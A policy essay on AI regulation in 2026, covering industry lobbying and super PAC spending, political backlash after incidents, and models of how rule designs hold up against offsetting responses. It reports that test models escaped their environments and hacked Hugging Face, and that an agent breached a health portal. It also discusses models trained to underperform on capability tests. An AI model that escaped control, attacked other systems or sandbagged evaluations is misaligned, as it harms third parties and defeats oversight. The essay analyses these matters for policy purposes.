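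Leading the Future's biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the super PAC spent more than $8.1 million against Bores in the June Democratic primary. Public First, a rival network that is backed by Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

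By July, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future supported had won their primaries. But a group can easily build a good record by backing candidates who would have won anyway. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In the largest of these, Leading the Future's groups spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the race.

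The spending also caused trouble inside OpenAI. Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes the reversal to pressure from employees. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Election results may understate the money's influence. A legislator who watched the industry spend $8 million against Bores might decide not to sponsor a safety bill, and that decision wouldn't appear in any voting record. But money from AI's growth now funds both sides. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have funded pro-safety groups, and Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on the condition that none of it is spent on elections. The lobbying loop is weaker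 if some of the industry's new money supports stricter rules.

### What the incidents changed

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. SB 53's disclosure rules didn't cover the hack, so OpenAI's report was voluntary.

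On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed a year earlier, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. It proposed a narrow definition of an incident, covering conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise confidential information. This definition closely matches the hack that had just happened.

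Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September. He told state agencies to speed up work on two new laws about AI auditors, neither of which requires a developer to hire one. He also asked for recommendations on mandatory independent checks, auditors based inside companies, and kill switches. Two years earlier, he had vetoed similar measures in SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits and a way to shut models down. The November recommendations included state safety standards and independent testing.

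Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the House committee responsible for much of technology policy, supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

Lobbying and then backlash to a scandal moved US policy on chip exports in opposite directions within a year. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the government agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. In late October 2026, the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed a woman close to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes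 how members of both parties then pushed for stricter export controls. Within three weeks of the first report, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to protect advanced chips.

The public is angry about data centres as well as dangerous models. More than half of voters told an NBC exit poll in November that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. An earlier Gallup poll found that 70% of Americans opposed having a data centre in their area, mostly because of concerns about the environment and quality of life. A politician could satisfy many of these voters by restricting data centres without doing anything about AI agents that hack other companies. If developers then built the same data centres elsewhere, the restriction would do little for safety.

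Backlash can also produce rules about other harms. In September California passed Adam's Law, named after a teenager who killed himself after using ChatGPT. It requires chatbot companies to take reasonable measures to protect children and makes them liable if they don't. The law may save lives, but it has little bearing on whether a developer loses control of a model.

### Do large companies want rules that hurt small ones?

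David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has called Amodei's proposals for federal legislation "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to serve itself. On this view, large companies support rules that start-ups can't afford to follow. If so, OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for regulation is weak evidence of how dangerous they think AI is.

This explanation doesn't fit the state frontier laws well, because their revenue threshold exempts most start-ups from the heaviest duties. The objection would be stronger against a licence that developers of every size had to obtain.

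Large companies can also benefit from supporting rules that require little of them. OpenAI endorsed the three state laws, but they mostly require things that leading developers already do. Anthropic avoided having to follow Adam's Law by pointing out that it doesn't accept users under 18. Amodei's proposals are harder to explain this way, since they would let the government block risky training runs, including Anthropic's. A company could still support a strict rule in public while its lobbyists weakened the details, so its position on the final text matters more than its announcements.

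### Which loop was stronger by late 2026

Until the summer of 2026, lobbying mostly weakened or delayed AI rules. Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, New York's governor narrowed the RAISE Act to match a later California law, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules. The industry's clearest defeat was its failure to stop states from legislating on AI at all.

Since then the backlash loop has mainly affected what politicians propose and has changed little in the law. The three new federal bills would each create a regulator and let the government block dangerous models. But Congress has passed none of them, and California's SB 53 still has the gap that the Hugging Face hack exposed. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry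 accord*).

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him with everyone voting would take 67 senators and 290 House members, so Democrats would need to win over 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the elections, and Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, expect its donors to regroup for 2028.

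### The cost of a slow response

Most of the measures in the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three bills, would take effect 18 months after it became law. In Gan's race, the entire takeoff at full speed takes 18 months. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, which would be about 15-fold over 18 months.

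A late start also makes a large difference in AI Safety Camp's small model. With a ratio of 2, capacity levels off at twice its starting value. If the limiter starts 18 months late, capacity has already grown eightfold and levels off at 16 times its starting value, even though the political response is just as strong.

California isn't much faster. Its bills usually take effect in the January after they pass, so an audit requirement passed in 2027 would normally begin in 2028. SB 1047 would have required audits from January 2026. Legislators need a two-thirds vote to make a bill take effect immediately.

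Governments can act faster without new legislation. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October 2026, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, a year before Illinois's audit duty begins. But a president can drop such a demand as quickly as he made it, and the September accord isn't enforceable either. The SAFE AI Act would combine legislation with fast executive action by letting the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt development almost as soon as the act passed.

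Reporting rules can also shorten the delay, because nobody can respond to an incident they don't know about. AI Safety Camp's team argues that even a light transparency law could matter a great deal if it helps governments respond sooner. The backlash in August began with a hack that OpenAI could legally have kept from California's regulators.

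## Which rule designs keep their effect when others respond?

In an invented example, AI development worldwide carries a total risk of 100 units. A rule covers the developers responsible for 80 of those units and halves the risk from everything they do. If they comply and nobody else responds, their risk falls to 40 units, the other developers' risk stays at 20, and the total falls to 60.

Now suppose a fifth of the covered activity moves out of the rule's reach. The activity that stays carries 32 units of risk and everything outside carries 36, for a total of 68. The rule now reduces risk by 32 units, compared with a direct effect of 40, so the offset share is 20%. If everyone outside also becomes 1.5 times as risky, perhaps because they rush to exploit their advantage, the total rises to 86 and the offset share to 65%. The rule backfires only if that factor is above about 1.9.

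In general,

total risk = c(1 − l)(1 − h) + (100 − c + cl)m

where c is the risk the rule covers, h is the cut it makes, l is the share of covered activity that leaves, and m is how much riskier the outsiders become. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the invented example | Total risk after responses | Offset share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 65% |
| The rule covers 95 units instead of 80 | 74 | 45% |
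| Nobody leaves | 70 | 25% |
| Outsiders don't become riskier | 68 | 20% |
| The rule cuts risk by three quarters instead of half | 70 | 50% |

A stricter rule helps only if it doesn't drive out many more developers. If cutting risk by three quarters made two fifths of the activity leave, total risk would be 90, higher than under the milder rule.

Most designs mainly change one of these numbers. A common rule and duties along the supply chain raise c, and updating a threshold stops c from shrinking. Market-access rules lower l. Chip controls and commitments that depend on what rivals do are meant to lower m. Audits, fines and subsidies mostly affect h. Publishing research findings lowers m among the developers who publish but may raise it elsewhere.

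### One speed limit for everyone

When a rule on development speed applies to every domestic developer, those that comply don't fall behind their domestic competitors. In Gan's model, such a common rule reduces risk nearly four times as much as one developer's restraint. The reduction remains large when Gan doubles the length of a full-speed takeoff to 36 months, with a common rule cutting the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 4%.

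Developers still have an incentive to cheat under the rule. A developer that secretly gets a month ahead improves its odds against each rival by about 8%, just as it would in an open race. The rule also doesn't cover foreign developers unless their governments join.

After a car flew into the fence at Talladega in 1987, NASCAR slowed every car at its two fastest tracks by requiring a plate that restricts airflow to the engine. The rule put no driver at a disadvantage, because every car had a plate. But cars with nearly equal power run in tight packs, where one mistake can wreck a dozen of them. A speed limit on all AI developers might also keep them close in capability, which in the model by Armstrong and colleagues tempts them to cut corners on safety. Such a limit would therefore need safety requirements alongside it.

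### Sales, suppliers and chips

A market-access rule, like the EU's carbon border charge, removes most of the reason to relocate but doesn't cover models that a company never sells. A government could close part of that gap by making access conditional on how a company treats all its models, including those it uses only for research. The US Food and Drug Administration does something similar when it inspects foreign drug factories and blocks imports from those that fail. If a developer leaves the market rather than comply, customers there lose access to its models.

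Placing duties on the whole supply chain makes it harder for companies to pass responsibility to one the rule leaves out. Laufer and colleagues used their backfire model to show that a weak duty on only the business that adapts an AI model can make the product less safe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) adds competition and gets a more encouraging result.

In Tsoy's model, one company supplies a language model to several businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The supplier pays for some safety training and then negotiates a fee with each business. Each business adds its own safety training and competes with the others for sales. Accidents such as bad legal advice cost a business b/n^β, where n is the amount of safety training data behind its model. With β = 0.5, four times the data halves the cost.

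In Tsoy's model, businesses tend to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's total profit, because a business with fewer accidents can take sales from its competitors. The supplier may invest too little because its fees capture only part of the benefit. A minimum standard for either side raises investment in safety, whereas in Laufer and colleagues' model it can backfire. Tsoy attributes the difference to that model's simpler cost formula and its lack of competition and bargaining. But a strict standard reduces profits, which could slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market.

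The model excludes catastrophic risks by design, and a business using AI, such as a travel agency, could not fix them. The useful duties for those risks fall further up the supply chain, on companies that rent out computing power or make chips. For example, President Biden's administration wanted cloud providers to identify certain customers. That would help to find a small developer renting chips, but the largest developers increasingly run their own data centres.

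Chip controls slow developers who would never obey a safety rule, but those developers can still train more efficiently, smuggle chips, or build a domestic chip industry. In an older forecast, CNAS, a Washington think tank, expected developers restricted to older chips to be at about a tenfold disadvantage by 2027. But it also expected the cost of training a model of any given ability to fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year.

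On those figures, the controls would delay a developer by about 20 months, or longer because the developer wouldn't get the cost reductions that come from better chips. The controls also reduce chipmakers' sales.

### Commitments that wait for rivals

A developer or a country can promise to hold back once enough others have made the same promise. The Montreal Protocol worked this way at first. It took effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled, so countries that signed early did not have to bear the cost alone.

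It is hard to choose how many developers must sign before a pledge takes effect. If all five leading developers have to sign, one refusal is enough to keep them racing. If only three have to, the pledge starts sooner, but the other two are free to take customers from those that signed. The pledge also needs a penalty for breaking it.

*Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) tests voluntary agreements with penalties in an evolutionary model, where developers copy the strategies that earn the most. Developers can sign an agreement to act safely or stay out, and only those who sign and then break it face sanctions. This produced good outcomes in all the short races studied, whereas punishing every risk-taker sometimes stopped useful innovation. However, developers in the model mostly endanger themselves, and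 letting them stay out is much less attractive when a catastrophe would hit everyone.

The AI Futures Project suggests that companies reduce risk gradually. Once they all trust the same outside estimates of risk, each can lower its own risk a little and check that the others do the same. The group calls this "very fragile" because one company could start everyone racing again.

### Publishing findings at once

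One of Gan's remedies is for every developer to publish its capability findings immediately, with no speed limit. They then all work from the same frontier, so a discovery brings everyone's finishing date forward equally. Each of the three developers still has a one-in-three chance of winning the prize, so none gains an advantage by hurrying.

Publication also makes each developer take the full danger into account. When developers share a frontier, one developer's research changes everyone's finishing date and everyone's hazard in the same proportion, so that developer no longer ignores the losses it would impose on the others. Developers therefore accept the same delay as under a common rule, and average research settles at the same 0.06% of computing power. Removing only the contest for the prize would leave average research at 0.33% and the probability of catastrophe at 12% instead of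 6%.

Gan describes three ways a publication rule can lose its effect. First, a developer that publishes late has a head start for as long as it waits, and a three-month delay improves its odds against each rival by about 25%. Second, developers that keep research private again have a reason to speed up. Third, foreign rivals can read whatever American companies publish, which the model leaves out. Criminals with enough chips may also benefit from findings that help careful developers.

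The Human Genome Project is a partial precedent. In 1996 its leaders agreed to release DNA sequences within a day, which kept the participating laboratories from hoarding them. Celera, a private competitor that hadn't made the same promise, used the public data to assemble its own version of the human genome.

The AI Futures Project would therefore limit compulsory publication within the United States mainly to safety research, and require full openness only under a deal that includes China. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of their computing power on research whose results and code they publish. If a company tried to pass off capability work as safety work, it would have to publish that work too, and every competitor could benefit without using its own computing power. But if the rule demands too much openness, companies may keep their best code out of these experiments, making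 the safety research less useful. The group suggests starting at around 5% of computing power and raising the share once the details are worked out.

### Thresholds, audits, fines and subsidies

Updating a threshold maintains its coverage but gives companies less certainty. If regulators base the updates on capability tests, a company could train its models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appears.

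Audits and fines mainly reduce noncompliance, so they protect a rule's direct effect more than they prevent responses that offset it. Fines have to be larger when violations are less likely to be caught. If a company gains $100 million by skipping a test and has a one in five chance of getting caught, only a fine above $500 million makes skipping it unprofitable on average. The EU could fine a large developer that much, but Illinois could only impose a much smaller fine.

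Making the AI supplier liable for accidents changes little in Tsoy's model. One likely reason is that the supplier already bears some of the cost, because customers who see the danger negotiate lower fees. Liability may work better in markets where customers can't see the danger and so don't ask for a discount.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021) compared punishments with rewards in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments Through Negative and Positive Incentives*. Punishing unsafe developers slowed them down, but it also reduced innovation where the risk was worth taking. Rewarding safe developers avoided that problem and could speed up safe development. These are early results from an abstract model, and it isn't clear that a reward that speeds up frontier AI is good. Jensen and colleagues' finding that small subsidies can increase risk is another reason to tie payments to safety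 work that someone can inspect.

Testing before release is a stronger rule if the tester can block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this point about a proposed federal framework that relied on CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. CAISI would have to evaluate each model but couldn't block it, and a developer could release the model if CAISI missed the deadline. If CAISI could finish five evaluations in time and companies had 20 models ready, 15 could be released without a completed test. Companies could weaken the rule just by continuing to release models quickly.

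### The 2026 pacing proposals

The *Pacing the Frontier* letter of 28 July 2026 asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatures from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and elsewhere when *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on it. Developing the tools slows nobody down, but it would shorten the delay before a limit took effect if governments later agreed on one. It could also encourage companies to hurry before that limit arrives, as landowners did with their pine trees.

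The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, answered the letter with recommendations that include using the US dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways of checking compliance. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, its researchers Fist, Khan and colleagues accept that there is evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research, but are less sure how much this will speed up capabilities. Preparing is sensible given those doubts, because little is lost if the acceleration never comes.

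The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, sets out four actual rules:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers until better rules are ready.
- **Fixed shares of computing power.** For example, at least 70% goes to outside customers and 25% to published safety research.
- **An age limit on AI researchers.** Companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.
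- **A cap on risk.** Outside assessors estimate the danger from each company, and the government sets a maximum.

All four would bind every American frontier developer, which removes the domestic race as a reason to resist. But companies could get around each one differently. During a pause, a company might stockpile training data for the day it ends. Under fixed shares, it might pay an outside customer to generate training data and send it back. The group would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data, and would put auditors inside each company to check.

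Fixed shares would leave 5% of computing power for capability research, and the group assumes that the safety research would advance capability as much as another 5% would. In Gan's model, limits of 5% and 10% on all companies leave the probability of catastrophe at 40% and 52%, respectively. But companies in the model devote only 5% to safety, so the probability might be lower under the proposal.

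The age limit deals with the problem of powerful models that stay inside the company, because a model would normally reach the public before it could help build its successor. The limit would also do little harm if sceptics are right that AI won't accelerate research much. But an auditor would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, and companies would have strong reasons to dispute those decisions.

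The AI Futures Project considers the risk cap the best option if done well and the easiest to do badly. Its example allows each of three companies a risk of roughly 1% a month, to cut the total risk from 75% to about 40%. Three companies at exactly 1% would together reach 40% after 17 months. If the rule stretched an 18-month takeoff to 30 months, the cap would need to be nearer 0.6% to keep the total near 40%. Companies would also press the assessors for lower estimates, and a government could use a subjective judgment to punish a company it disliked. A rule that sets a fixed share of computing power is harder to abuse in that way.

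None of the four binds China. The group estimates that the American lead is four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because it relies partly on copying American models and methods. If the lead is six months, Chinese developers would then advance at about half the frontier's former pace. In the invented example, m would be below 1 for these rivals, so their response would add to the rule's effect for a while. The one-year estimate is a judgment, and it would be wrong if China's own research is stronger than the group thinks. The United States would also have to be willing to relax the rule in time.

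### Amodei's five principles

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and then coordination with China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) develops this plan into an outline for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on capability that depend on progress in safety.

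According to a summary by the investor Michael Parekh (2026), the proposed law would require companies to assess the risk whenever they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, and testers could block training as well as release. Both provisions would cover models that companies never sell. Like the AI Futures Project's rules, the law would set a common rule for American developers but would not cover foreign ones. Amodei wants tighter chip controls to slow foreign developers.

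The speed limit proposed by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei would make companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. He recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for the law, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for itself (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, 2026). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate and supposes that reaching the decisive level of capability might take six more generations of models.

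Even six waits of 14 days would delay development by less than 84 days, since the older model keeps working in the meantime. If a new model makes research s times as fast as the old one did, a wait of w days costs

delay = w(1 − 1/s)

With s = 2, a 14-day wait causes a delay of seven days, so six generations take six weeks longer. With a 90-day wait, they would take about nine months longer. With s = 10, the 14-day wait causes a delay of almost 13 days, so the measure works best when acceleration is most dangerous.

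A company might avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count as "significantly more capable". The AI Futures Project's age limit wouldn't have this weakness because it applies to every model, however small the improvement.

Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. In an essay, Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In Gan's level race, falling six weeks behind lowers a developer's chance of winning the prize from 33.3% to 31.1%. Investors didn't seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, although they had been volatile since the company went public earlier that month.

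### Antitrust, power, verification and lost benefits

Competing companies that agree to slow down may break competition law. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Even the White House accord could raise legal questions, since its signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards. Gan notes that US guidance judges qualifying joint research and standard-setting by their effects instead of banning them outright. Gan also suggests treating limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices or output. A speed limit set by law would mostly avoid the problem, because the companies wouldn't have to make an agreement with each other.

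The objection that these rules concentrate power is harder to answer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial races make AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning when its chief executive proposed slowing down. A limit that holds every developer to the same pace does preserve the leader's position. This objection is weaker if a legislature writes the law and people the companies don't pay enforce it, and OpenAI also says democratic governments should make these choices. But the government itself might misuse the power to stop a company. Rules that leave officials little discretion lower that risk, even if they fit the danger less closely.

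David Sacks wants no approval system. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told the companies to slow down on their own and let product liability discipline them. Liability covers dangers that no regulator thought of and, unlike a threshold, can't become obsolete. But a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be nobody to sue. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* says that prevention is more valuable when harm is difficult or impossible to reverse. Amodei wants both safety rules and liability, and would let people sue a company even if it had followed every rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, arguing that liability alone can't align companies' incentives with safety.

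Compliance is easier to verify at home than abroad. Auditors with the same access as employees can check how a company uses its computers, and staff can report cheating. Bank supervision is a precedent, though an imperfect one, since supervisors had identified problems at Silicon Valley Bank well before it failed. An agreement with China would probably need equipment that monitors data centres directly and ways to find secret ones. The AI Futures Project thinks work on that equipment should start now.

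Slower development also delays new medicines and other benefits, and some people will die in the meantime. As a rough calculation, if advanced AI brings equal benefits every year for 50 years, a one-year delay loses 2% of them, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of losing everything by more than about 2 percentage points. Gan's common rule delays the end of the takeoff by a little over four years, which loses about 8.5% of the benefits. It lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points in the high-risk case and 21 in the low-risk case. Someone who thinks the probability of catastrophe is only 2% would reasonably refuse such a long delay. Customers would still have today's models throughout, and under the AI Futures Project's rules companies would have more computing power to serve them.

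### Designs against responses

The table compares how the designs handle four responses, assuming that somebody enforces them.

| Design | Rivals speed up | Development moves abroad | Work shifts to what the rule doesn't count | Developers take more risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule on speed | Stops it at home | Doesn't stop it | Stops some, with auditors inside | Stops much of it |
| Market-access rule | Limits those who sell there | Removes most of the gain | Misses internal models | Doesn't stop it |
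| Duties along the supply chain | Doesn't stop it | Limits it if suppliers are at home | Stops shifting between companies | Depends on the standard |
| Chip controls | Slow rivals without chips | Limit it where chips need a licence | Encourage efficient training | Don't stop it |
| Commitments that wait for rivals | Stop it among members | Don't stop it | Don't stop it | Depends on the pledge |
| Updated thresholds | Don't stop it | Don't stop it | Stop some of it | Don't stop it |
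| Immediate publication | Stops it among publishers, helps outsiders | Doesn't stop it | Misses private research | Removes the reward for speed |
| Audits and fines | Don't stop it | May encourage it | Stop some of it | Don't stop it |
| Subsidies for safety work | Don't stop it | May discourage it | Depend on what counts as safety | May increase it |

Each design has gaps, so combining designs matters more than choosing the best one. A common speed rule with auditors inside companies addresses the domestic race, and chip controls slow the foreign rivals that the rule can't bind. A market-access condition covers foreign companies that want American or European customers. Some designs conflict, though. For example, publishing every capability finding would give away much of what chip controls are meant to protect.

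### What to watch after the rule starts

A regulator who tracks only the companies under a rule can badly misjudge the rule's effect. In the invented example, risk from the activity still under the rule falls by 60%, from 80 units to 32, but total risk falls by only 14%. Most of the warning signs below are changes over time, so the regulator needs figures from before the rule began.

| Indicator | Warning sign |
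|---|---|
| Share of the most capable models that the rule covers | It falls even though the definitions haven't changed |
| Sizes of training runs | Many stop just below the threshold |
| Location of new training runs and data centres | Covered developers move projects they had planned at home |
| Progress of developers outside the rule | They improve faster than their earlier trend |
| Time between the end of training and release | Companies use their best models internally for longer |
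| Division of computing power | Capability research rises along with safety research |
| Auditors' workload | Models go into use before anyone finishes checking them |

Each of these changes can also have causes unrelated to the rule. A company may build abroad because electricity is cheaper there, and an outside rival may speed up because of a discovery. The evidence of a response is stronger when the changes begin soon after the rule and are largest among the companies most exposed to it.

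Incident reports need particularly careful interpretation, because a rise may mean that development has become more dangerous or that companies have started reporting honestly, and a low number may mean very little. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI didn't report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office about its agent's breach of an Australian health portal in June. The institute attributes this at least partly to uncertainty about which incidents the law covers. The United States has had similar trouble with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the incidents that companies must report still had no settled definition four years after the law passed.
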